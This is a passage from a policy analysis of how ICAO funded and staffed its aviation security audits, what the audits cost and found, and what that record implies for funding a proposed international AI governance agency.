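ICAO began 2011 with $4.05 million in voluntary money for its new security strategy. By the end of March 2013, according to ICAO (2013), Chile, Japan, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and the United States had added $2.73 million, and other income had come to $390,000. The paper uses only a dollar sign, but the amounts are almost certainly in Canadian dollars, because the opening balance closely matches the C$2.56 million that ICAO expected to have left from the old Plan of Action plus the C$1.5 million that Canada had already provided.

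ICAO had asked for C$4.77 million for 2011 to 2013, and nine months before the period ended it had about 50 percent more than that. But only five governments had contributed since January 2011, compared with 53 in the first years of the old plan.

| C$ thousand | Spent, January 2011 to March 2013 | Forecast, April 2013 to December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping states meet the standards | 1,920 | 5,290 |
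| Raising awareness of security | 648 | 790 |
| Responding to new threats | 290 | 225 |
| Total | 2,858 | 6,305 |

Two-thirds of the spending went to helping states. ICAO sent assistance missions to more than 55 of them, choosing mainly those with the worst audit results. It also increased the number of regional security officers from four to seven, enough to support all its regions. Under the old plan, it had struggled for years to fill such posts.

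The money for new threats supported work that followed a 2010 plot in which bombs were found in printer cartridges sent as air cargo. ICAO brought governments together to agree on stricter cargo rules, which the Council adopted in November 2012. Under the awareness heading, ICAO held regional conferences in cities including Caracas and Kuala Lumpur, and then a world conference in Montreal, which 132 member states attended.

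ICAO warned that the fund would be $1.99 million short by the end of 2016 without further donations. The warning was less alarming than it sounds, because the forecast assumed that ICAO would spend about C$1.7 million a year, a third more than it had been spending, and five governments had just given more than the missing amount in a little over two years. Still, the fund paid for posts at headquarters and in the regions, so ICAO could have lost staff if donations had stopped.

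### Lent auditors

In the same 2013 paper, ICAO named three priorities for voluntary support from 2014 to 2016. One was to introduce continuous monitoring, the risk-based audit method it has used since 2015. ICAO was again seeking outside help with the audits, two years after it had finished moving them into the regular budget.

Some of this help had continued all along. Between 2011 and 2013 Canada, France, Switzerland and the United States each lent an experienced specialist long-term to ICAO's "ASA Section", almost certainly the aviation security audit section. Sixty-eight states and the European Union also lent experts to the security programme for short periods.

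In 2022 to 2024, long-term loans of staff to the security audits were down to one, from the United Kingdom. The safety audits had long-term staff on loan from eight states, including Canada, China, France and the United States, and from the European Union's aviation safety agency. Across ICAO as a whole, 76 staff were on loan in 2025, 66 of them at no cost to ICAO, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*. ICAO had 676 staff of its own.

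ICAO published no figures to support its statement about growing dependence, which covered both audit programmes. The security audits had four experts on long-term loan in 2011 to 2013 and one a decade later, which suggests that their dependence fell. But a programme can receive less help and still depend on it more if the regular budget no longer covers the work. Experts on long-term loan also serve as team leaders, so losing even one could force ICAO to cancel or delay several audits.

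The money is harder to trace. ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 13* (2025) includes a draft resolution noting that the security audits had recovered from the COVID-19 pandemic and that ICAO had carried out more of them in the past three years, "largely funded by voluntary contributions". This could mean that donors paid for most of the audits, or only for most of the increase.

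ICAO's *Financial Statements and Reports of the External Auditor* (2026), which covers 2025, gives an idea of which is more likely:

| 2025, C$ million | Regular budget | Voluntary and other funds | Value of lent staff | Regular budget's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and border formalities | 18.5 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 83% |
| Safety | 41.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 86% |

Outside sources supplied at most C$3.8 million for all security work, including the audits. The regular budget for the security audits in 2026 is about C$3.0 million. Even if the whole C$3.8 million had gone to the audits, donors would have paid for little more than half of their cost, and some of that money certainly went to assistance. Donors therefore probably paid for most of the increase, though the estimate is rough because it combines figures from different years.

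In the same draft, delegates asked the Secretary General to bring the staffing and activities of the security audits into the regular budget "as soon as possible". Ministers had used the same words in Montreal in 2002. The committee recommended the text to the full Assembly, so ICAO's members evidently did not think the move completed in 2011 had settled the matter.

### Who pays now, and how promptly

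Like the old plan's fund, the voluntary fund for aviation security is short of new contributions but holds a large balance. In 2025 it received C$716,000 and spent C$2.46 million. It ended the year with C$9.1 million, enough for more than three and a half years at that rate of spending. Some of this may be earmarked for uses other than audits, but the balance again weakens ICAO's case for more contributions.

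Donors also have many more causes to choose from at ICAO than they did in 2002. Security received only 4 per cent of the C$17.5 million in voluntary contributions in 2025. The environment fund received C$3.0 million, and the fund that helps states build up their aviation systems received C$3.6 million.

The largest contributors have changed as well:

| 2025, C$ million | Assessments received for the year | Voluntary money | Value of lent staff |
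|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 13.7 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Japan | 7.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Germany | 6.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| United Kingdom | 4.7 | 2.9 | 0 |
| France | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

These figures cover all of ICAO's regular activities and exclude the office space that some governments provide. The United States gave a third of all donations in the first years of the security plan, but in 2025 it provided only staff and no voluntary money. The United Kingdom and France gave the most, and Saudi Arabia gave as much voluntarily as it paid in assessments.

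In 2025 China paid more in assessments than the United States, whose payment was about 11 per cent of what ICAO was due that year. The United States had owed 25 per cent of the total in 2002. ICAO's list shows what it received from each government but not what each owed, so the low figure may reflect a smaller American share, late payment or both.

Late payment is a persistent problem. At the end of 2025, 43 states owed most of the C$26.0 million in unpaid assessments. The total had ranged from C$14 million to C$29 million since 2019, with no steady trend. Twenty-one states that were behind only on the current year owed more than half of the 2025 total. Eight others, which were at least three years behind and had made no agreement to pay, owed C$5.3 million.

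States paid about 87 per cent of their 2025 assessments within the year, down from 94 per cent in 2002. Assessments are still far more reliable than the old appeals for security money. The account for late payments of old debts, which ICAO once used to fill gaps and help fund the security plan, has no money available for the 2026 to 2028 budget.

### The budget for 2026 to 2028

In March 2025 ICAO offered its members three budget options in a brochure, *Aviation 2026–2028 Investing in Safe Skies, Sustainable Future*. The first was the familiar zero nominal growth. The second, zero real growth, would add enough to cover inflation. The third, a zero-based budget, started from the cost of the work ICAO thought most important instead of from the previous budget.

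| C$ million | Approved for 2023–2025 | Zero nominal growth | Zero real growth | Zero-based | Approved for 2026–2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 318.2 | 315.7 | 335.0 | 405.2 | 334.6 |
| Other sources | 39.4 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Total | 357.6 | 357.6 | 377.0 | 447.2 | 376.6 |

The zero-based budget would have cost C$89.5 million more than zero nominal growth, but it was still well below the C$703.5 million that ICAO calculated it would need to carry out its whole business plan for the three years. ICAO had an interest in making the cheaper options look bad. The brochure lists at length the harm they would do, including a higher risk of accidents and security incidents, but does not estimate how much that risk would rise.

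The Assembly approved C$376.6 million in October 2025, almost exactly the amount needed for zero real growth. It reached this figure by adding a one-time C$18.9 million to assessments that otherwise stayed flat. According to ICAO's *Budget of the Organization 2026–2027–2028* (2025), the extra sum will not count towards the starting point for the next budget. Governments therefore agreed to pay more for three years without committing to the higher level afterwards. The previous budget included a similar one-time sum of C$15 million for internal reforms.

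The new total is 5.3 per cent higher than the old one, but ICAO said that the additional income only partly made up for the effect of inflation and a smaller reserve, which it put at C$22.2 million. ICAO also relies more on income from training, publications and other services, which are to supply C$26.7 million. If that income falls short, ICAO will draw on its working capital and then turn to member states for the rest.

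Security audits receive C$9.2 million over the three years, or 2.4 per cent of the budget, and safety audits receive C$22.9 million. The audits may get more from the one-time C$18.9 million for safety and security. ICAO had not yet decided how to divide that money when the Assembly approved the budget.

The Assembly endorsed a Strategic Fund, with a target of C$10.5 million, to fill part of the remaining gap. It works much like the 2002 appeal, with a suggested contribution for each state and no penalty for giving nothing. The main improvement is that ICAO wants unrestricted contributions, which it can move among safety, security and other priorities.

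Between 2002 and 2006, unrestricted gifts came to 57 per cent of what ICAO requested. If governments give at the same rate now, the fund will raise about C$6 million. Even if the fund reaches its target, it and the one-time assessment will together cover only a third of the C$89.5 million gap. The Council described the fund as a "transitional and exceptional measure". Ministers had also presented voluntary money for the security audits as temporary, and replacing it took nine years.

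ICAO also held its first high-level pledging event during the Assembly. In a news release, it praised commitments from 13 states, the European Union, Airbus and Boeing, but gave no amounts. The manufacturers' commitments are notable because the old security plan had recorded no income from industry in its first two years. China, the United States, Japan and Germany, the four countries that paid the most in assessments that year, were not on the list. ICAO linked the event to an appeal that focuses on helping states that lack money or expertise, so much of what donors promised may go to assistance instead of audits.

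### Flat budgets or more work

ICAO says it is short of money because its budget has not grown enough and governments keep giving it new work. Both explanations are partly true. If inflation has reduced the value of the audit funding that ICAO moved into its regular budget by 2011, a larger budget could make up the loss. But ICAO will probably still need donors if the work grows faster than any budget governments would accept.

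The budget rose from C$273.1 million for 2011–2013 to C$376.6 million for 2026–2028, or by about 2.2 per cent a year, close to ordinary inflation. The allocation for security audits fell from C$10.3 million to C$9.2 million over the same period. With inflation of 2 per cent a year, the audits would have needed nearly C$14 million to keep the same purchasing power.

The older figure probably includes overheads that ICAO now lists separately, so this is weaker evidence of erosion than it looks. If overheads made up a third of that figure, the money for the audits themselves has roughly kept pace with inflation. Erosion is also an incomplete explanation because ICAO was already seeking donors' help with the new audit method in 2013, before inflation could have had much effect.

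The audits have become more complicated. ICAO has revised the questions that auditors ask to reflect new rules on cargo, access control and the certification of screeners. It also trains officials in each region to prepare for audits, and sends missions to check whether states have corrected the most serious faults. But the number of audits has not grown, partly because states have asked to postpone them. ICAO carried out 28 in 2025, about the same as its yearly average for 2022 to 2024. For 2008 to 2010 it had planned about 30 a year and 40 follow-up visits. There is little sign that a rising number of audits overwhelmed the budget.

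Work outside the audits has grown more clearly. Since 2010 governments have given ICAO new tasks on carbon emissions, cyber attacks, drones and public health emergencies. Environmental work now receives C$25.4 million over three years, nearly three times as much as the security audits. ICAO says that because of tight budgets it has lost expertise in fields such as aircraft noise and accident investigation, as well as some of its ability to help developing countries on site. Its published examples of these losses do not include audits, so it may have protected audits better than other work.

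Governments disagree about which of these tasks ICAO should drop. At the 2025 Assembly, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that some of ICAO's programmes and its climate financing initiatives had "nothing to do with the safety, security and efficiency" of air transport, GreenAir News reported. Governments that want ICAO to do more about the climate are unlikely to agree. But a government could share Duffy's view and still support the security audits, which are much closer to ICAO's original purpose.

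The audits therefore seem to still need donors more because other work competes for money than because the regular budget has stayed flat. A larger regular budget would not necessarily solve the problem, because ICAO has hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of other plans waiting for money. In 2007 the Council set a target for how much of the security plan the regular budget should cover, and the Secretariat came close to meeting it. Governments that want to end the audits' dependence on donors would probably have to set another such target, with a specific commitment to pay for the audit posts.

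## What the audits cost, delivered and found

In the first cycle, ICAO audited almost every member state, at a cost of about $70,000 per audit in voluntary contributions from governments. Two years after their first audit, states met the security standards much more fully, and the audits probably account for a good part of that improvement. It is harder to tell whether the improvement lasted.

### How many audits ICAO carried out

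ICAO planned to audit every member by the end of 2007 and came close. ICAO's *The First Cycle of USAP Audits and Follow up Visits* gives the final total as 181 states and one Special Administrative Region of China. ICAO could not send teams to the other nine states because of the security level the United Nations had assigned them.

| Period | Audits | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2002 to July 2004 | 45 | 26 |
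| August 2004 to July 2007 | 124 | 41 |
| August to December 2007 | 13 | 31 |
| January 2008 to June 2013 | 178 | 32 |
| 2022 to 2024 | 84 | 28 |

ICAO made 77 follow-up visits by July 2007 and had made 172 by the time it finished them in 2009.

ICAO worked fastest in the years when donors paid for nearly everything, but this is weak evidence in favour of voluntary funding, because ICAO planned a slower pace for the second cycle. It had six years to audit its members instead of five, so it aimed for only about 30 audits a year, and it slightly exceeded that rate. ICAO's *Strategic Objective B* counts 15 audits in the last six months of the cycle, so the pace held to the end.

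Since then, states have done much to slow the programme. Between 2022 and 2024, ICAO carried out 114 security audit activities, including seminars and auditor training as well as 84 audits, and postponed another 34 at states' request. States asked to postpone about 30 per cent of audits. If all 34 were audits that never took place, ICAO would otherwise have carried out 118, or 39 a year, nearly its best rate in the first cycle. The postponements prevented at most 34 audits, since ICAO may have made some of the visits later.

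ICAO announces each year's schedule the previous June, but complains that many requests to postpone arrive very late. It then has too little time to prepare an audit of another state, so it often has to cancel. A cancellation also disrupts the on-the-job training of new auditors and the order in which ICAO planned to visit the riskiest states. In 2025 the Council asked the Assembly to urge members not to postpone "without a compelling reason".

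Postponement was less of a problem for the safety audits. In the same three years, ICAO carried out 97 safety activities and postponed only ten at states' request. Its twice-yearly bulletin names the states that defer a safety audit, which may discourage some from deferring.

More money would not solve this problem, because hiring more auditors would not make a government ready to receive them. The American TSA also postponed about 30 per cent of its planned visits to foreign airports in fiscal year 2005 (90 of 303), but GAO attributed this mainly to a shortage of inspectors, which a larger budget could in principle fix.

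### What an audit cost

ICAO did not publish a cost per audit, but its budgets allow several estimates.

| Basis | Cost, US$ | Audits | Cost per audit, US$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit project, 2002–2004, partly forecast | 4,308,000 | 60 expected | 72,000 |
| Audit project, 2005–2007, forecast | 8,338,000 | 120 planned | 69,000 |
| Audit section, 2008–2010, planned | 7,842,000 | 90 planned | 87,000 |
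| All voluntary spending on the Plan of Action, 2002–2007 | 21,927,000 | 182 carried out | 120,000 |

The forecast for 2005 to 2007 is the most useful, because by then ICAO had written its manuals and knew what a visit involved. It comes from a paper that ICAO prepared in August 2004 for that year's Assembly. A month later, ICAO raised the total to about $8.5 million, or about $71,000 an audit. The forecast number of audits is also realistic. ICAO expected to reach 60 by the end of 2004 and finished the cycle with 182, so it must have carried out about 120 in between.

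Of the $69,000, about $40,000 was for 16 staff at headquarters and $29,000 was for the visit itself. For a team of four, the visit cost about $7,200 a person in travel and related costs. An audit cost ICAO less than one of those 16 posts, which cost about $101,000 a year.

The higher figure for 2008 to 2010 overstates the cost of an audit, because the audit section also handled some 120 follow-up visits in those years, although regional offices did much of the work. If a follow-up visit had cost as much as an audit, the average would have been $37,000. The true cost of an audit lay between that and the higher figure.

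The last row counts the whole cost of the Plan of Action as audit spending, including training courses, regional officers and legal studies. It uses ICAO's mid-2007 estimate for that year's spending. No reasonable way of dividing the voluntary money could give more than $120,000 an audit.

But this ceiling covers only voluntary contributions, and governments paid in other ways too. About $2.2 million from the regular budget went to the plan in each of the two three-year periods. Adding that money raises the ceiling to $144,000.

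The largest cost missing from the $69,000 is the salaries of the auditors whom governments lent. A typical team had three of them for eight days, or 24 working days. Their time was worth about $11,000, assuming the average cost of ICAO's own audit posts and 220 working days a year. This excludes preparing for the audit and writing it up. TSA officials told GAO that one of their own visits took about four weeks to prepare for, carry out and write up. If each lent auditor spent that long on an ICAO audit, the three auditors' time was worth about $27,000.

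A fuller estimate is therefore $80,000 to $97,000 an audit. Over the first cycle, governments would have provided $2 million to $5 million in auditors' time that was not in the plan's accounts. These sums are rough, because ICAO's average includes clerical staff, who cost less than senior security experts, while some governments pay their experts far less than ICAO would.

None of the estimates includes what an audit cost the audited state. The government had to pay for its officials' time and for corrections, such as new inspectors or better fences. For some states, the corrections must have cost far more than the audit.

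ICAO's regular budget includes C$9.2 million for security audits from 2026 to 2028. If ICAO keeps to 28 audits a year, it will have about C$110,000 for each, not counting any donations or lent staff. Twenty years of inflation could explain most of the difference from the earlier figures.

### What the auditors found

The early audits showed that many governments had no good way of checking their own airports. ICAO wrote in *A roadmap to better security* (International Airport Review, 2005) that most audited states had very few qualified security inspectors and some had none. In some countries, the responsible authority also lacked the legal power to make an airport or airline correct a fault.

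By August 2007 ICAO had analysed audit results from 162 states. For each standard, auditors had made no recommendation, recommended minor enhancements or called for major improvements. For example, they recommended a minor enhancement if a state's national security programme was outdated and called for a major improvement if the state had no programme.

Almost every state had a security programme, and only 1 per cent of the results for programmes called for major improvements. The share was about a third for security training, just over half for national oversight and enforcement, and about the same for the certification of screeners, the people who search passengers and bags. Governments had mostly written down what their airports should do, but many could not make sure that the airports did it or that the screeners were competent.

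Poor control of access to restricted areas topped ICAO's list of common faults at airports. Airports often failed to enforce the rules in those areas, including the one requiring staff to display identity cards. Many did not properly check cargo bound for passenger flights, and the quality of screening varied widely. In the seven areas of airport security that ICAO scored, 10 to 21 per cent of results showed a need for major improvements.

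These airport results look better than those for national oversight, but in most countries ICAO visited only the main international airport, which governments probably looked after best.

### Did the audits cause the improvement?

ICAO's best evidence for the programme comes from 74 states it had revisited by the summer of 2007. At the first audit, 31 per cent of results on the national-level standards needed no recommendation. By the follow-up visit, this had risen to 55 per cent, and the share requiring major improvements had fallen from 18 to 7 per cent.

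That is a large change in two years, but the audits may not have caused all of it. ICAO reported that governments had given security high priority since September 2001 and that many had spent more on equipment. The European Commission and the TSA were also inspecting airports, so in a country like Belgium nobody could say whose visit had prompted a particular repair.

Some states were also still adapting to new rules. ICAO's stricter version of Annex 17 took effect in July 2002, four months before the first audit, and in 2004 ICAO found that several of the common difficulties came from those changes. States would probably have adopted some of the new requirements within a few years without being audited.

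Because ICAO audited states at different times, those audited earlier can be roughly compared with those audited later. A proper test would compare audited states with similar unaudited ones, but ICAO audited nearly every state, and the nine it missed were too dangerous to visit.

The 74 states had their first audits by about the middle of 2005. Most of the other 88 states in ICAO's analysis had theirs between then and the middle of 2007, while ICAO was making its follow-up visits to the 74. If the general concern about terrorism explained the whole improvement, the 88 should have done about as well at their first audit as the 74 did at their follow-up.

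ICAO did not publish separate results for the 88, but the share of national-level standards with no recommendation can be calculated from the other figures as (162 × 34 − 74 × 31) ÷ 88, or about 37 per cent.

| Share of results | 74 states, first audit | 88 states, first audit (estimate) | 74 states, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| National level, no recommendation | 31% | 37% | 55% |
| National level, major improvements | 18% | 18% | 7% |
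| Airport level, no recommendation | 30% | 38% | 53% |
| Airport level, major improvements | 18% | 14% | 7% |

The airport figures are plain averages of the seven areas.

The 88 states did only a little better at their first audit than the 74 had at theirs, and clearly worse than the 74 did on ICAO's return visits. On this comparison, the general trend explains between a quarter and a third of the rise in results that needed no recommendation. The rest seems to be related to the audit.

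This is fairly good evidence that the audits worked, but ICAO did not choose the order of its visits at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The 88 may also have prepared for their audits by studying ICAO's summaries of common faults. If so, the programme had already helped them, and the comparison understates its effect.

The follow-up visits are a more serious problem because each state knew roughly when ICAO would return and had a list of the faults it would look for. A government could have trained its screeners a month before the visit and let standards slip a month after it. The figures show that states corrected the faults the auditors had pointed out, but not whether a new team arriving unannounced would have found the airport as secure.

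The choice of states probably matters less. ICAO did not return to some countries because they had no corrective action plan or had made too little progress on it, so the results leave out some of the worst performers. But it skipped only about ten of the 182 states in total. If those ten had not improved at all and the others had improved by the 24 points ICAO measured, the average would still have risen by nearly 23 points.

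In its 2007 report, ICAO told the Assembly that the audits had been "instrumental" in finding security problems and recommending solutions. It took the follow-up results as proof of states' commitment, which is a more modest claim than saying that the audits caused the improvement, and it did not try to separate the effect of the audits from everything else. ICAO later added that a substantial amount of work remained and that progress varied between regions and often between neighbouring states. In *The Universal Security Audit Programme (USAP)*, a paper for the same ICAO Assembly, the United States said more bluntly that a small number of states had made "little or no progress" in correcting their faults.

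### Evidence from American inspectors

Outside researchers can't check ICAO's figures, because the results for individual states are secret. The TSA's inspections, which use many of the same standards, are a partial substitute. Of the 128 airports the TSA assessed in fiscal year 2005, 46 met every standard the inspectors used, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010).

The TSA found much the same faults as ICAO. A 2011 GAO review of the previous five years of TSA inspections listed access control and the screening of passengers and bags as common weaknesses. Some airports had serious or "egregious" failings. Because the TSA and ICAO inspected separately, the overlap is good evidence that ICAO's auditors were identifying real problems.

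The test above does not help decide whether ICAO's audits made airports safer. The TSA could have provided a much better one, because it had access to inspection results going back to 1997, five years before ICAO's first security audit. An analyst could have checked whether each airport's results changed after ICAO's visit. But by 2011 the TSA had not analysed how its results had changed over time. GAO did its own analysis for fiscal years 2012 to 2016 and found considerable differences between regions, much as ICAO had.

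GAO asked the TSA in 2007 to measure whether its inspections of foreign airports improved security, and four years later the TSA still had no such measure. Its officials argued that they could find faults but had no power to make a foreign government correct them. They also feared that governments would resent being treated as if they answered to the United States. One official added that inspectors might judge airports less objectively if the agency's success depended on the scores.

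GAO replied that an agency can measure results it influences but does not control. It suggested measuring the share of faults that a government corrected after the TSA's advice or training. GAO was still recommending such measures in a later report on air cargo, the public version of one from October 2018.

ICAO had the same difficulty, since it has no power over airports either, but it did better than the TSA by publishing before-and-after figures in 2007. The official's warning about objectivity still applies to ICAO, because the regional staff who usually made its follow-up visits were judging progress that they had helped bring about and that ICAO wanted to show donors.

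GAO criticized the TSA for placing airports in five categories, from full compliance to egregious failure, without clear criteria for telling them apart. The same criticism may apply to ICAO's audits. ICAO's standards are broad and open to interpretation, as GAO pointed out, so two teams could disagree about whether a fault needed a minor or a major improvement. Some of the change between an audit and a follow-up visit may reflect a different assessor.

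### Scores at the end of 2024

At the end of 2024, the average state scored 72.01 per cent on ICAO's sustainability indicator, which measures a state's oversight system, and 70.65 per cent on compliance with Annex 17. These scores are not comparable with the 55 per cent of 2007, so they cannot be used to judge whether security has kept improving. The 2007 figure counts only results that needed no recommendation, and ICAO has since changed both what it measures and how it calculates compliance, so there is no continuous series from the first audits to the present.

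The order of the weaknesses is more informative than the averages because it depends less on the scoring method. States' own inspections and tests, which ICAO calls quality control, had the lowest score of the eight critical elements, at 55.60 per cent. Auditors were already reporting in 2004, twenty years and several hundred audits earlier, that many states did not inspect their own airports properly. The next lowest scores were for the resolution of security concerns, at 62.41 per cent, and certification and approval, at 64.62 per cent.

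The safety audits show a similar pattern, with the lowest scores for resolving safety issues (57.14 per cent) and supervising airlines and airports (63.07 per cent). This work depends on inspectors, whom a government has to pay and train every year, while a law passed once can keep its full marks for years. An audit can reveal a lack of inspectors and assistance can train the first group, but neither pays their salaries.

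ICAO had 24 unresolved significant security concerns, in 11 states, at the end of 2024. It had confirmed ten during the previous three years and four had been resolved, which implies that the total rose from about 18 at the start of 2022. ICAO carried out few audits during the pandemic, so some of the concerns it found in 2022 to 2024 may have existed for some time, and the increase does not necessarily mean that airports became more dangerous. But states were clearly slow to resolve the concerns that ICAO had confirmed.

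The 17 preliminary concerns that states dealt with before ICAO posted them are the clearest cases in which a correction quickly followed an audit. The contrast with the 24 unresolved concerns suggests that most governments able to fix a serious fault do so quickly, and that those still on the list are unable or unwilling to act.

ICAO does not publish the names of the 11 states on the security list, but it does name the states with unresolved safety concerns. At the end of 2024 these were Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

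Postponed visits make all these scores less reliable. TSA officials told GAO that compliance at an airport can deteriorate significantly between inspections, and they tried to return to the riskiest airports every year. ICAO returns to the average member only about every seven years, and later if the government asks for a delay. Part of the 2024 average must therefore come from audits done several years earlier.

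## What the record means for an international AI agency modelled on ICAO

Several researchers have proposed an international AI agency, modelled partly on ICAO, that would set minimum standards and check whether governments enforce them. Most proposals describe the agency's work in some detail but include little about who would pay for it. ICAO's security audits give some idea of the funding problems such an agency could face, although AI differs from aviation in ways that matter for both staffing and funding.

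### What the proposals take from ICAO

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states create an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies. Each government would license the developers of the most capable AI models and the operators of large data centres. The organization would check that each government's rules met the international minimum and that the government could enforce them. Military AI would need separate agreements.

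Certification would matter because member states would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A state might have to put these bans into its own law before it could be certified. Governments usually need political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but here the punishment would be automatic unless they found the will to stop it.

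The model comes from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. ICAO audits how well a state oversees aviation safety, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar that state's airlines from the United States if it finds the oversight below ICAO's standards. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) use the same precedent for an "Advanced AI Governance Organization", one of four institutions they consider. They write that states prohibit flights from places without "ICAO-certification".

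ICAO audits states but does not certify them, and the American authority makes its own assessment. An AI agency whose certificates decided who could trade would have more power than ICAO, so governments would have more reason to dispute its findings. It would also have to publish the result of each audit, because customs officers would need to know which countries had passed. Because the reports of ICAO's security audits are confidential, those audits are a poor model for that part of the plan, and ICAO's safety audits are a closer one.

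Trager and colleagues argue that such a system can work, citing a fall in aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft, engines and navigation must explain much of that improvement. ICAO's follow-up visits after the first security audits are narrower evidence but more useful here, because they measure what governments did after an audit.

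More recent proposals are often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an agency that would audit compliance with shared standards, use cryptography to monitor some requirements remotely, and perhaps later send auditors into data centres. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists the IAEA among the most common models for enforcing AI standards, but warns that diplomacy moves slowly compared with AI development and that industry could capture such an agency.

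The legal scholar Jianyun Huang still drew on ICAO in 2026, arguing in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* for a treaty-based organization that could set binding standards. Huang credits ICAO's success to Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to report any departure from a standard, and would combine that kind of expert standard-setting with IAEA-style inspection. Article 38 costs little to run, but it relies on states to report honestly. ICAO began auditing because some members doubted that others were doing what they had promised.

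### What they say about money

Trager and colleagues write that a group of like-minded states could "invest in" the new organization, but they give no budget or formula for sharing the cost. They expect developing states to take part cheaply, because the organization could monitor companies on their behalf. That would add to the organization's costs. Ho and colleagues suggest that financial and technical support might persuade states to adopt the standards, but do not say where their governance organization would get the money.

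Huang proposes that advanced member states pay into an assistance fund to help other countries obtain technology, but has no plan for the organization's running costs, such as its inspectors' salaries. ICAO, by contrast, secured money for its audits before it secured money for assistance.

In July 2026, 29 countries including China, Russia and Indonesia signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports its aims and founding members but no budget. Two months later, leaders of more than 30 countries signed a separate appeal led by Finland and Norway, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to Komaitis's *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026), they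 want to explore a new institution that could set standards and help verify them.

Some proposals would start with a smaller group. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could begin and draw in others through trade. Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, wants the European Union to lead. A smaller group could agree sooner, but its members would have to pay the whole cost until others joined.

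Work on an international AI agency has generally neglected funding. The main exception is *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), which compares the budgets of 20 international organizations and estimates that an AI body that enforced standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year. The range is wide because none of the 20 does quite the same job. Curl also argues that the body should be able to do its core work even if all voluntary contributions stopped, because it will have to make decisions that upset powerful members. ICAO's security audits did not meet that test until 2011, and it is doubtful whether they meet it now.

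### A hypothetical agency with ICAO's donors

Suppose an AI agency asked for $100 million a year in voluntary contributions, and governments gave the same percentages of the amount requested as they did for ICAO's security plan from 2002 to 2006. This is one case and not a forecast.

| US$ million | Unrestricted | Earmarked | Total received | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 (ICAO's 2002) | 84.8 | 12.0 | 96.8 | 3.2 |
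| Year 2 (2003) | 38.2 | 38.9 | 77.1 | 22.9 |
| Year 3 (2004) | 54.2 | 9.9 | 64.1 | 35.9 |
| Year 4 (2005) | 66.0 | 13.6 | 79.6 | 20.4 |
| Year 5 (2006) | 49.3 | 18.0 | 67.3 | 32.7 |
| Total | 292.5 | 92.4 | 384.9 | 115.1 |

Over five years, the agency's total shortfall would exceed a full year's budget. The second year would be the hardest to manage. Total income would fall by about $20 million, but unrestricted contributions, which the agency could spend as it liked, would fall by $47 million. If the agency had hired staff based on its first-year income, it could not pay them all from the second year's unrestricted contributions.

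With hindsight, the agency could have spent $58.5 million of unrestricted money every year without running out, because the surplus from the first year would just cover the later gaps. But at the end of the second year, its managers would know only that this income had fallen by more than half. If they cautiously never committed more than the worst year's income, they would spend $38.2 million a year and finish with about $100 million unspent. Donors would then wonder why the agency was asking for more, as ICAO's donors could have.

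The first-year figure is probably too high for a new agency, because about $12 million of it corresponds to old budget credits that ICAO's members had not claimed, and a new agency would have no such credits. ICAO also asked the United States for only about $1.3 million a year, which an official could find without much trouble. A legislature would be more likely to argue about $25 million, which is a 25 per cent share of $100 million. But governments may care more about AI than they did about airport audits, and a serious accident could make them generous for longer.

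A shortage of voluntary money would probably affect assistance first, as it did at ICAO. This would hurt states much more in a system with trade bans than it did in aviation, where a state that did badly in a security audit received a confidential report. A state that failed an AI audit could lose access to markets and chips, and then have to wait for a donor to help it build a regulator.

The service that Trager and colleagues propose for small states has the same weakness. If a country relies on the agency to monitor its AI companies and donors stop paying for the monitoring, the country no longer meets the standard. To avoid this, the agency would have to pay for the monitoring from compulsory contributions. So far governments seem more inclined to treat paying for such help as optional. The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence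 capacity-building* (2025) considers voluntary ways to pay for building countries' AI skills and resources.

### Where AI differs from aviation

ICAO carried out its first security audit 14 months after the September 2001 attacks. A crisis can start an audit programme quickly, but ICAO already had a treaty that nearly every country had joined, an annex of security standards, a trust fund and a method it could borrow from its safety audits. An AI agency would need most of these before it could audit anyone.

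Trager and colleagues want governments to agree on the structure of their proposed organization within six months of a summit. They note that governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month in 1944. But ICAO did not begin compulsory audits of any kind until 1999, 55 years later, so the date of a treaty is a poor guide to when inspections will start.

Finding auditors would be a bigger problem than the treaty. Every country with an airport has people who know something about airport security, so governments could lend ICAO most of its auditors. Knowledge of the most capable AI models is concentrated in a few companies, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, and Komaitis writes that too few institutions can test such models independently. An AI agency that borrowed experts from the companies would have a conflict of interest. If it borrowed them from the few governments with strong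 AI institutes, other governments might suspect the experts of spying.

That suspicion would be hard to dismiss, because rivals would pay for what an expert learns about how a company trains its models. Partly for this reason, Trager and colleagues think the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation. American airport inspectors met similar suspicions abroad, though what they saw was worth far less. The agency might therefore have to hire its own evaluators at salaries that compete with the companies', which would make it much more expensive than ICAO's programme.

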